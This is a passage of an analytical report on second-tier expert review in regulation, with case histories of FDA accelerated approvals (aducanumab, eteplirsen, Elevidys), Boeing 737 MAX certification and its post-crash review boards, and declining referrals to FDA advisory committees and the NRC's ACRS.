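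The surrogate endpoint was the reduction of amyloid plaques. In November Dunn had told the committee that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate, and the agency had said in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. Neither the committee nor the internal council had considered the idea. The committee's third vote came closest, but it was on whether aducanumab affected the disease process in the brain, not on whether clearing plaques was likely to help patients.

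On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) thanked the committee's chairman in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* for the members' insight into the challenges facing patients, families and doctors. Three members resigned, one of whom called the approval probably the worst in recent American history. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* records the complaint that the process "made a mockery" of the committee's role.

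The FDA also approved a wider use than the trials had tested. The trials had enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, but the FDA suggested and then approved a label covering Alzheimer's disease in general. It reasoned that the antibody should bind to amyloid at any stage of the disease, and that patients who got worse during treatment should not fall outside the approved use. Some of Biogen's team leaders had feared that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility. A month after the approval, following public criticism, Biogen requested a narrower label and the FDA agreed.

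### The FDA's defense

The FDA's internal review acknowledged that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but found it appropriate, because Alzheimer's patients had so few treatments and Dunn thought Study 302 might be "a home run". Fortune (2022) quotes the agency as saying that frequent contact with companies is part of its job because it needs adequate information to make decisions. This is reasonable, because two identical trials had produced different results, and the FDA could hardly work out why without Biogen's data and the people who had run the trials. House investigators objected that the FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analyses that might have justified Dunn's optimism.

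Officials defended accelerated approval as a way to give patients earlier access while requiring Biogen to verify the benefit. They pointed to a link between plaque reduction and slower decline in one of the trials, and to similar findings for two other antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab. Some of those findings appeared after the committee met. In a statement that Good Morning America carried, the FDA said it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data and had already begun making changes in line with the House committees' recommendations. These included keeping records of all substantive contacts with companies and setting rules for joint briefing documents.

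The dissenting statisticians may have made mistakes too. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* argues that the statistical review got several key inferences wrong and that the clinical review was too dismissive of Study 301.

The evidence on whether the approval was accommodation is mixed. Dunn and his colleagues seem to have believed in the drug early on, which suggests honest conviction. The heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centers also supported accelerated approval, and neither ran the office that had worked with Biogen. But the two panels that took a fresh look at the trials, the advisory committee and the internal council, found the case for traditional approval weak. The exclusion of the statisticians and the refusal to delay the meeting also fit accommodation better than ordinary scientific disagreement.

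The committee may have achieved more than the approval suggests. Its votes made traditional approval harder to defend, and accelerated approval at least required another trial, although Biogen had until August 2029 to finish it. The votes also gave buyers a public reason to hesitate. Several medical centers, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. The launch price of $56,000 a year and the known safety risks would have worried them anyway. Biogen earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021. In January 2024 it said it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial before the trial could show whether the drug worked.

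### Eteplirsen: overruling both tiers

Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen to help some Duchenne patients produce dystrophin, a protein their muscles lack. The company first sought approval on evidence that patients moved better. FDA reviewers found those data unreliable and directed Sarepta to use dystrophin as a surrogate endpoint instead. They then concluded that the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit.

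In April 2016 the advisory committee narrowly agreed with the reviewers, with an official vote of eight to five against the drug. One member who had voted no said he had pressed the wrong button, which would make the vote seven to six.

Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug center, approved eteplirsen anyway. She argued that the disease was fatal and had no available treatments, and that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to continue research on this and similar drugs. Sarepta's funding may matter to patients, but it isn't evidence of whether eteplirsen works.

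The head of the office that led the review filed a formal dispute, the only one HHS OIG found among the 24 drugs it examined. Memos in the file describe Woodcock taking a large role early in the review, helping to plan the committee's meeting, speaking at it, and making clear that she would approve the drug whatever the reviewers concluded. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner, found her involvement appropriate and declined to overturn her finding, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Eteplirsen Approved After Contentious Internal FDA Debate*. If the memos are accurate, the committee had little chance of changing the outcome, because the official who would normally act on its advice had already decided to approve the drug.

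The approval also affected later reviews. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs on the same surrogate endpoint, with effects similar to eteplirsen's. Sarepta won the first of these approvals only after an appeal. A reviewer of another drug saw no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier decisions. Staff now treated Woodcock's concession as a precedent, and the FDA convened no advisory committee on any of the three drugs that could have questioned it. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a confirmatory trial of two of the later drugs had missed its main goal. Eteplirsen's own trial, due to finish in 2021, had not confirmed a benefit when HHS OIG published its report in January 2025.

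### Elevidys: a committee that was more lenient than the staff

Elevidys, another Sarepta product, is a gene therapy that makes muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin. FDA reviewers doubted that this protein predicted a benefit, and an early placebo-controlled trial had failed to show an overall improvement in movement. But in May 2023 the advisory committee voted eight to six in favor of accelerated approval. In June, Peter Marks, the director of the FDA's biologics center, overruled his reviewers and approved the therapy for four- and five-year-olds who could walk.

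A larger trial missed its main goal that October, although Sarepta emphasized better results on secondary measures such as the time patients took to stand up. In June 2024 Marks overruled his reviewers again. He also overruled two senior officials in his center, and extended the approval to most patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. This time the FDA did not consult a committee.

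In 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. A third patient had died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy with the same type of viral carrier. In July the FDA, which Marks had left that spring, asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then paused them, and about a week later resumed shipments for patients who could walk. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk and added a boxed warning about liver injury.

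Elevidys remains on the market for patients who can walk, but its sales are declining. Its maker, Sarepta, appointed a new chief executive in July 2026 after losing most of its market value in two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

The November 2025 restriction reversed a part of the 2024 decision that rested on the surrogate endpoint alone. No committee had reviewed that part. A committee meeting in 2024 might have produced a public objection, but the 2023 committee had been more willing than the staff to accept the surrogate, so a second meeting might not have gone differently.

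### When the FDA followed its advisers, and when it was right not to

The FDA did act on negative advice about Makena, a drug intended to prevent preterm birth. Before the drug's approval in 2011, FDA reviewers had doubted both the surrogate endpoint and the trial. The statistician wanted a second trial but eventually agreed that the company could run it after approval. The second trial failed in 2019, and an advisory committee voted nine to seven to withdraw the drug. The FDA announced in October 2020 that it intended to do so, but the company demanded a hearing. A second committee voted fourteen to one for withdrawal in October 2022, and the FDA removed the drug in April 2023.

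The committees made the withdrawal easier to defend, but the FDA already had a strong reason to act because Makena had failed the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The case also shows the risk of postponing questions, since the statistician's original doubt was well founded and patients took the drug for twelve years before the FDA acted on it.

Selinexor is one of the cancer drugs that the FDA approved after its advisers had asked it to wait, and this decision turned out better for the agency. In February 2019 the committee voted eight to five to wait for the results of a randomized trial in multiple myeloma, but the FDA approved the drug that July. The results, released in 2020, showed that patients who took selinexor with two other drugs went about 14 months before their disease worsened, compared with about nine and a half months for patients who took only the other two. These patients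 had less advanced disease than those for whom the drug was first approved, so the trial did not fully answer the committee's question. It did show that the drug was active, and waiting would have denied it to people with few options left.

The FDA's judgment about amyloid also looks better now than it did in 2021. A confirmatory trial found that lecanemab, which also clears plaques, benefits patients. The agency converted lecanemab's approval to a traditional one in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. But Roche's gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed to slow decline in two trials in 2022. The successes do not show that aducanumab works, nor do they contradict the committee's votes, because the FDA never asked the committee whether plaque reduction would predict a benefit.

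### Papers, questions and members

On aducanumab, the wording of the questions limited the committee more than the briefing document did. Members could object to the document's slant, but they couldn't vote on a ground for approval that the FDA had not raised. A committee chair may suggest extra questions, but only in consultation with the agency. FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) also introduced Study 302 as the "primary evidence" and Study 103 as "supportive" before asking about Study 103. These labels accurately described Biogen's case, but members had to argue against terms they had not chosen.

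The eteplirsen committee voted on the legal test, which was whether there was substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. This combined two questions, whether the drug raised dystrophin and whether the increase was large enough to matter, so a member could vote no for either reason. The aducanumab committee voted only on the equivalent of the first question, whether the drug affected the disease process. In both cases, officials would have learned more from separate votes on the effect and on what it predicted.

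The answers offered on the ballot also matter. Six members chose "uncertain" on the aducanumab question about the disease process. A yes-or-no ballot would have made them pick a side, and the result would have looked more decisive than their opinions were.

Temporary members can decide a close vote. Patient representatives, for example, often join a committee for a single meeting. Three of the six members who supported approving eteplirsen were patient or consumer representatives, and most of the six cited patients' testimony. Choosing one or two different people could have reversed the votes on eteplirsen and Elevidys, and the FDA may already know its reviewers' views when it chooses temporary members. Replacing two members would not have changed the first or last vote on aducanumab.

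### Who checks the senior officials

HHS OIG had concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals in its sample: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. All three were among the ten drugs it had picked because interviewees had already raised concerns about them. None of the 14 drugs it chose at random had similar problems. Open conflict of this kind is therefore probably uncommon, although with only 14 drugs the true rate could be almost one in five.

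In 2022 Congress ordered the FDA to create a council of senior officials from several centers to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to this council. It suggested those where reviewers disagree, an advisory committee raises serious concerns, or a company relies on analyses it had not planned. This would have made referral mandatory for the kinds of decisions in which senior officials overrule staff or advisers.

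The FDA refused. It said that officials would waste scarce time studying other centers' applications, and that a center director who had advised on a drug might be unable to hear a later appeal over its withdrawal. It offered to have each center's own leaders advise on such cases instead. For eteplirsen and Elevidys, those leaders had themselves overruled the staff. The council might not have stopped aducanumab either, because the heads of three centers with seats on it (drugs, biologics and cancer) had supported that approval.

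On May 18, 2026, HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented. The same day, it recorded that the FDA had carried out its other recommendation, to document meetings with companies properly.

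## Aviation case histories: boards formed after the accidents

The FAA approved the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, apparently without any independent panel. When it reviewed them again after two crashes, several outside groups also reviewed the redesign or the agency's earlier work.

### Delegation and MCAS

In aviation, the first tier includes some of the applicant's own employees. The FAA lets certain engineers at a manufacturer, called authorized representatives, decide on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, notes that Congress has encouraged this delegation. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 who worked in Boeing's program. The FAA can make any decision itself, but an office that small has to leave most of them to Boeing.

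The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and this made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

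Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after MCAS activated more than 20 times, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after it activated four times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same airplane. They survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer motor.

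### What the FAA's staff knew before 2017

FAA engineers knew that MCAS existed, but many did not know how powerful it had become. Boeing first presented it as a small addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabilizer. A 2013 internal Boeing email shows that an authorized representative agreed to this description, which Boeing chose in order to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

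The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers and the group responsible for pilot training did not. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training group.

A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

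Most of this was not accommodation, because staff can't concede a point they don't know about. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture, and some of its evidence suggests accommodation by managers. FAA managers sided with Boeing on certain designs that the agency's specialists had judged potentially unsafe. One dispute was over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. As with eteplirsen, officials above the staff made the concession. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report, but a draft survey of the FAA's safety employees found that many thought their senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

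There is no sign that an independent technical panel examined MCAS before certification. Aviation Week's *FAA Specialists Reviewing Boeing 777X Certification Work* reports that the FAA had used advisory boards before, but usually for a specific problem and often after an aircraft had entered service. A panel that read only Boeing's summaries would have seen a minor change to a familiar system. If it had requested the failure analysis, it might have asked, even without Boeing's undisclosed test results, why software that could move the stabilizer by itself depended on one sensor.

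A second opinion might have been more valuable between the two crashes. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. In December the agency estimated in a risk analysis that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials now knew the danger, but they accepted a weak temporary measure and let the airplane keep flying, though they expected pilots who followed the procedure to cope until the new software was ready. No outside panel reviewed that decision.

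### Four reviews with different questions

The FAA and the Transportation Department set up three outside reviews after the second crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refused to rely on the FAA's approval and carried out its own review.

| Body | Question | Members | Access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | How did the FAA certify the original flight controls? | Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators | Certification documents; briefings from the FAA and Boeing | FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently |
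| Special Committee, 2019–2020 | Does the certification process work? | Outside experts chosen by the transportation secretary | Briefings and interviews | It is effective but needs changes |
| Technical Advisory Board, 2019–2020 | Is the redesigned MCAS compliant and safe? | Twelve federal experts, eight of them from the FAA | Boeing's data and engineering simulator | Yes, once others had completed 11 tasks |
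| EASA, 2019–2021 | Is the modified airplane safe to fly in Europe? | EASA's own staff | Boeing's data, simulators and EASA's own flight tests | Yes, with some extra conditions |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, led by a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, came closest to asking whether the first tier had failed. It reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function. The reviewers thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special analysis of this new use of the stabilizer if they had understood the details. They also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of its authorized representatives. These findings point to missing information and too much delegation more than to staff who saw the danger and gave in.

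The Special Committee had a broader mandate and reached a milder conclusion. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao created it in April 2019 to review aircraft certification objectively, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). Walker's *Five experts who reviewed FAA certification procedures* describes its co-chair Lee Moak as a retired airline pilot and former union president who ran a consulting and advocacy company. The committee called the certification process effective and opposed anything that would "systematically dismantle" it or its use of delegation, FreightWaves reported in *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

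The two reviews can both be right, because a process can have an excellent record over thousands of approvals and still fail badly on one system. A good overall record is therefore a weak argument against a second tier of review, whose purpose is to catch the rare serious failure.

### What the Technical Advisory Board tested

The board evaluated the redesigned software, the emergency procedures and the pilot training. The new software compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that the pilot can no longer control the plane's pitch.

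The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) gives biographies of the board's members, who included specialists in software, human factors and flight testing. Eight of the twelve worked for the FAA, as did the staff they were checking. Two came from the Volpe center, which, like the FAA, is part of the Transportation Department, and one each came from NASA and the Air Force. The Air Force member, Matthew Kiefer, testified alongside the FAA's administrator at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2019, while the board was still at work.

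The members relied on material that Boeing presented to them between May 2019 and October 2020, and ran their own tests in Boeing's engineering simulator, which has a fixed cockpit. During the original design work, Boeing had decided that several MCAS activations in a row were no more dangerous than one, because the pilot would fully correct each of them. In their most revealing test, the board's pilots found that they had to trim repeatedly, with considerable attention, to keep control. This contradicted an important assumption in the original safety analysis, although the accident reports had already cast doubt on it.

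The board began work before the FAA office that oversees Boeing had finished reviewing the certification data, so the two reviews ran in parallel. The ACRS, by contrast, normally reads a draft of the staff's conclusions. The parallel timing protected the board from adopting the staff's view of the problem. It also left the board fewer staff conclusions to overturn, and its report does not describe overturning any important ones.

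### What the board asked for and what it got

Most of the 11 tasks required before the MAX could fly again involved analyses, checklists or training. The board found inconsistent probabilities in Boeing's fault trees (diagrams of the failures that could combine to cause an accident), and Boeing supplied a final version in August 2020. The board also noticed that Boeing's overall safety assessment had not formally considered how MCAS and the trim system interact with the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift. Boeing responded with a document explaining how its existing analyses covered such combinations, and the board accepted it.

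The first tier, not the board, found the most serious problem on the list. In simulator tests, the FAA office that oversees Boeing found that a very rare fault in the flight-control computer could push the nose down unacceptably. Boeing reclassified the fault as catastrophic and made the airplane's two flight-control computers monitor each other. The board then tested the new monitoring and accepted it. The board had reviewed the software in May 2019, before this change, and reported no problems with how Boeing and its supplier had developed it. That review assumed that the software's requirements were complete, but they later changed.

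The board at first agreed with FAA staff that a computer-based course would be enough training for pilots. In January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training, and the FAA's final requirements included a session in a full flight simulator, a stricter condition than both tiers of review had first accepted.

Another item concerned the wheel that pilots turn by hand when the electric trim is off. According to Boeing's figures, turning it could take more than 50 pounds of force. The board could not check the figures because the wheel in Boeing's simulator did not behave like the real one. It asked FAA staff to test in a full flight simulator whether turning the wheel required exceptional strength, but closed the item after reading a Boeing report. The report contained data from real flights, which may be better evidence than a simulator, so the board could well have honestly agreed with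 Boeing. Still, a panel that asks for an independent test and then accepts the applicant's report should face the same questions as staff who do so.

The board also accepted less than it wanted on checklists. It thought the simplest solution was to combine the instructions for unreliable airspeed with those for two related alerts, as Boeing had partly done on the 747. The checklists stayed separate, and the board concluded that pilots could manage with better training.

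The board also listed eight tasks that could be finished after the airplane returned to service. Four were still open when the FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020. One would have helped pilots decide which alerts to deal with first, but it required Boeing to commit to a longer-term solution. Another asked whether to add a step to an emergency checklist. The other two were about pilot training, partly outside the United States. The board argued that most of the eight also applied to older 737s, which had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS. This was a reasonable ground for not delaying the MAX, but the board was left with little leverage over the open tasks once the airplane was flying.

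The FAA (2020) wrote that it and Boeing had adopted the board's recommendations. It also reported that more than 40 of its employees worked full-time on the redesign, for over 60,000 hours in all, and delegated no decisions about MCAS to Boeing. Because this first-tier effort was much larger than the board's, the safety of the redesigned airplane is poor evidence of what the board added.

### A foreign regulator as the second tier

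EASA examined more of the airplane than the board did. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that the agency would approve the design changes itself and carry out a broader design review. EASA's pilots flew the MAX in September 2020, including with MCAS switched off, and found it stable. The agency let it return to service in January 2021.

The two reviews led to different decisions about the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty sensor can trigger it continuously, which distracts the crew. The FAA asked its board whether pilots should be able to silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The board advised allowing this only if evaluations showed that the vibration interfered with safe flight. The FAA did not adopt the procedure, but EASA allowed it. EASA also temporarily barred the MAX from certain precision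 approaches and got Boeing to agree to develop a third, computed source of angle-of-attack data.

Congress later wrote two of these ideas into law. In December 2022 it exempted the 737-7 and 737-10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, from a deadline for new cockpit alerting systems. In return it required the computed angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off false stall warnings, including on MAX airplanes already in service. Others also asked for such changes, but EASA had pressed for them when American reviewers were prepared to return the MAX to service without them.

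A foreign regulator can keep an airplane out of its own market, which no American advisory panel can do. It also has its own test pilots and doesn't answer to the FAA. But when EASA approved the original MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA, it relied largely on the FAA's work and missed the problem. It added useful demands later, when it did its own review.

Foreign review has other limits as a second tier. The FAA notes that the foreign regulators all reviewed the same data from Boeing, so they could miss the same problems. EASA also deals with Boeing directly and could become too close to the company. The United States and Europe each need the other to accept their manufacturers' airplanes, which discourages close scrutiny in ordinary years. Because Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, is European, critics can dismiss a strict European review as protectionism.

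### What the 2020 Act requires

Section 108 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, sets out the duties of the expert team that the FAA must convene for each new type of large airplane. The team advises on new technology, features whose failure could be catastrophic, and which decisions the FAA should not delegate. It also reviews requests for exemptions and the final design documents.

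The FAA must answer each of the team's recommendations in writing, which makes this arrangement stronger than the MAX board's in that respect. The duty is also broader than the one the NRC owes the ACRS. But the recommendations and answers go into the project file, and section 108 does not require the FAA to publish them, so the arrangement is weaker than the MAX board's on disclosure. Congress receives a yearly report, through fiscal 2028, on each team's role and composition.

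Section 108 does not require the team to be independent either. The FAA chooses the members from its own staff and other federal agencies, and must include representatives of the office that certifies aircraft. The team also helps coordinate the review it advises on. A team could meet all these conditions and still be part of the first tier.

Other parts of the act deal more directly with what went wrong on the MAX. Applicants must now tell the FAA about any system that can command a safety-critical function without crew action, and about design changes that alter what they have already disclosed. A knowing violation can cost up to $1 million. Congress also ordered an appeals process for applicants and FAA certification staff. An FAA engineer whose manager sides with the manufacturer can demand a written decision from the head of aviation safety, but the appeal stays inside the agency and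 no court can review the result.

### How the FAA has used boards since

In February 2022 the FAA expanded its use of technical advisory boards to more projects, including small aircraft and drones, with the level of review depending on the risk. The FAA (2022) said this went beyond a key requirement of the 2020 act. A board may do second-tier review by checking whether the FAA's specialists "reviewed all major issues", or it may do its own secondary design review. Reuters reported that the agency would start boards earlier and use them on derivatives. Derivatives are new versions of existing airplanes, as the original MAX was.

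The board for the 777X, Boeing's new long-range airplane, was less independent than the one for the MAX. According to Aviation Week, about 16 internal FAA experts advised the certification team. They reviewed human factors, maintenance and safety assessments, and how crews would operate the folding wingtips. The board had no fixed schedule, and its work was not supposed to affect Boeing's timetable. Advice at this stage can catch mistakes before anyone has to defend them, but advisers who help shape a review are less able to judge it later.

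In May 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the 777X was not ready for an important stage of flight testing, partly because of an uncommanded pitch movement during a test flight. This shows that the first tier was willing to refuse after the MAX crashes, but it is not clear whether the board influenced the decision. No board report comparable to the one on MCAS appears to have been published for the 777X, the 737-7 or the 737-10, so outsiders can't tell what any board for those airplanes asked for.

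Congress also required a separate panel on Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority. According to AVweb's *FAA Forms Committee To Review Boeing Safety Systems*, its 24 members included people from NASA, airlines, unions and Airbus, as well as an MIT lecturer whose sister had died in one of the crashes. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA agreed with all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The panel's members were much more independent than the Technical Advisory Board's, but they reviewed an organization and did not have to decide whether a particular airplane was safe.

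### What a crisis board can show

The MAX board shows that specialists from outside a project can learn a complicated system and make specific technical requests. It is much weaker evidence on whether a standing panel would have caught MCAS in 2016. By the time the board met, two crashes had revealed the single sensor, the repeated activations and the pilots' difficulty with the trim. A standing panel would have had to pick MCAS out of hundreds of changes, from documents that made it look minor.

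The board also had unusual leverage. Regulators had grounded the MAX around the world, and the FAA needed other governments to trust its next approval. Boeing therefore had good reason to answer the board's questions quickly, and the FAA had a strong interest in reporting that it had taken the board's advice. A panel on an ordinary project would raise its objections without public attention, while the manufacturer was trying to meet a delivery date. The MAX board's record can't show how the FAA would treat an unwelcome recommendation under those conditions.

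When a board's assignment is narrow, a favorable report covers only the subject it was assigned. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The accident does not contradict the board's findings, because the board had approved a flight-control redesign. But it shows why a board limited to the cause of the last accident is a poor substitute for one that can choose new subjects.

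Even a standing body can stop working. The FAA had planned to ask its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee for help with new standards for electric aircraft engines, but the committee lost its members in August 2025, when the administration set out to dissolve and rebuild federal advisory committees. AIN (2026) reports that the FAA may now miss Congress's May 2027 deadline for the standards. Project teams of federal employees are less likely to be removed this way, but the officials who appoint them can also reassign them.

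## What happens when the agency chooses which cases are reviewed

The FDA now sends far fewer drugs to its advisory committees than it did in 2010, and since 2025 the NRC has narrowed what the ACRS reviews. Both agencies kept their panels but gave them fewer cases, or less of each case, to review. Comparing each agency before and after these changes shows how an agency uses the power to choose what is reviewed. The comparisons can't settle how staff behave when a second review becomes less likely, because each agency changed so much else at the same time.

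### The decline in drug referrals

An advisory committee considered 55% of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 and 6% of those it approved in 2021. The agency's drug center approved 21 novel drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2021, so the number considered by a committee fell from about 12 to about 3. If the FDA had still referred 12 drugs to committees in 2021, the share would have fallen to about 24% because the agency approved more drugs, and the rest of the decline came from referring fewer.

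The FDA's legal duty to refer new drugs to an advisory committee or explain why it hadn't stayed the same throughout this period. The explanation is usually about a sentence long, such as a statement that the application raised no significant questions about safety or effectiveness. An official who has just decided to approve a drug can easily write that, even if a committee might have disputed it. A duty to explain that was this easy to satisfy did little to keep referrals up.

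There are innocent reasons for the decline. The pandemic took up much of the agency's time in 2020 and 2021. In 2012 Congress also created "breakthrough therapy" status, which gives companies with promising drugs more frequent contact with senior FDA staff while they plan their trials. If the staff and the company settle more questions before the application arrives, fewer remain for a committee. These discussions may improve the applications, but long private discussions are also where the staff are most likely to accommodate the company, and we can't tell from the referral rate which happened.

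To find out whether staff became less careful, a researcher would have to compare drugs approved before and after the decline. The later group includes more treatments for cancer and rare diseases, which often reach the market after smaller trials. That difference could explain a higher rate of safety warnings in the later group, while a lower rate could be due to those drugs having been on sale for less time.

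Individual decisions are more informative. The FDA convened no committee on the three Duchenne drugs that followed eteplirsen, or on the 2024 expansion of Elevidys, although its own reviewers objected to some of these approvals. Its use of committees for Alzheimer's drugs was more mixed after the dispute over aducanumab. In January 2023 it granted lecanemab accelerated approval, based on the removal of amyloid, without consulting a committee. It consulted one that June, after reviewing a large trial that showed a benefit, and all six voting members agreed that the trial showed one. A committee also reviewed donanemab before its approval in 2024 and voted unanimously in its favor.

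An agency that wanted its advisers mainly for legitimacy would behave this way, consulting them once it expected a favorable answer. But the FDA could have chosen the same moments in good faith, because a committee has more to discuss when there is a large trial. The lecanemab and donanemab meetings count against the idea that an agency stops consulting a panel that has embarrassed it.

### Rejection letters and expert panels

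In autumn 2025 George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual products. He thought the meetings were too much work for companies and FDA staff, and redundant now that the agency published its rejection letters. Committees could still discuss broader subjects, such as how to regulate a class of drugs.

Publishing rejection letters is a poor substitute for a second tier of review. The letters show the public what the staff objected to, but staff who concede too much will usually approve the drug, and then there is no rejection letter to publish.

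Tidmarsh left in November 2025, but FDA officials still decide which disputed drugs get a second review. The agency has also refused to require its officials to refer contested accelerated approvals to its internal council.

The FDA also began holding informal expert panels in 2025 on subjects such as talc, antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. These panels have no charter and take no votes, and the agency picks the speakers for each event. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists criticized the antidepressant panel as unbalanced. Most speakers on the hormone therapy panel favored weaker warnings, and four months later the FDA announced that it would remove most boxed warnings from hormone therapy products.

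The speakers may well have been right about hormone therapy, since the warnings relied heavily on a trial in which many of the women were well past menopause. But if an agency invites people who already agree with it, their agreement doesn't test its position. The FDA's regular committees share some of this weakness, because the agency also chooses their temporary members. However, they also have standing members and a recorded vote that can go against the agency, as it did with aducanumab.

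### Executive Order 14300

For reactors, the change began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed an order titled *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In it, the administration complains that the NRC has tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the cost. The order sets a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the 2024 level.

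Section 4(b) of the order requires the NRC to cut the ACRS's personnel and functions to the minimum needed for its statutory duties. It also requires the committee's reviews of permits and licenses to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee must still review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor, because a statute requires it and a president can't repeal a statute by order. But the order can reduce how much of each application the committee examines.

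Other parts of the order make a second review more expensive for the agency. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on continued operation of an existing one within a year. To enforce these deadlines, the order caps the hourly fees the NRC can collect from applicants. Once the agency reaches the cap, it must pay for any further questions itself. Commissioners who can choose whether to refer a case will therefore have a reason not to, even if they think the committee's advice is good.

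The order also requires the NRC to reduce its staff, although teams that license new reactors may grow. For designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, the NRC must review only the risks that arise from the new use. This narrows the first tier of review much as section 4(b) narrows the second.

The committee began applying the order within months. According to an October 2025 notice summarized by PolicyRisk (2025), the committee would limit its licensing reviews to novel and noteworthy issues and take on other work only as directed. The Kemmerer permit was on the agenda for the same meeting, so the committee focused on what was new about Natrium partly because of the order.

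The ACRS was still advising on regulations in 2026. Its July 24 letter to NRC chairman Ho Nieh, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), addressed a large revision of the agency's licensing, oversight and siting rules. Members had discussed the proposal with staff at a meeting that month and in closed subcommittee sessions. Closed sessions let staff show unfinished drafts more freely, but they also make it hard for outsiders to know what the members first objected to. The AEC's staff had the same advantage in the 1950s, when they settled differences with the committee privately.

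### What the committee reviewed at Long Mott

Long Mott is a proposed plant in Calhoun County, Texas, with four gas-cooled reactors designed by X-energy. Together they would produce 320 megawatts of electricity and supply steam to a Dow chemical complex. The NRC staff finished evaluating the construction permit application in October 2026. Their *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) states that the committee reviewed the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics affecting the safety case" and reported on October 16.

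The staff had to cover everything else. Their chapter on the site is about 180 pages long and deals with aircraft crashes, explosions, toxic chemicals, floods, dam failures, storm surge, tsunamis, groundwater and earthquakes. Later chapters cover the risk assessment, the methods for analyzing accidents, and the estimates of how much radioactive material could escape. A committee looking for novelty would naturally turn to those chapters, because experience with water-cooled reactors is least useful there.

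Focusing on novel issues is a sensible way to use part-time experts, who are unlikely to improve on the staff's rainfall statistics. But a hazard that engineers have long understood can still be serious, such as an explosion at a chemical complex that four reactors are to supply. A strict novelty test might have excluded the committee's recommendation about explosions on the river near Grand Gulf.

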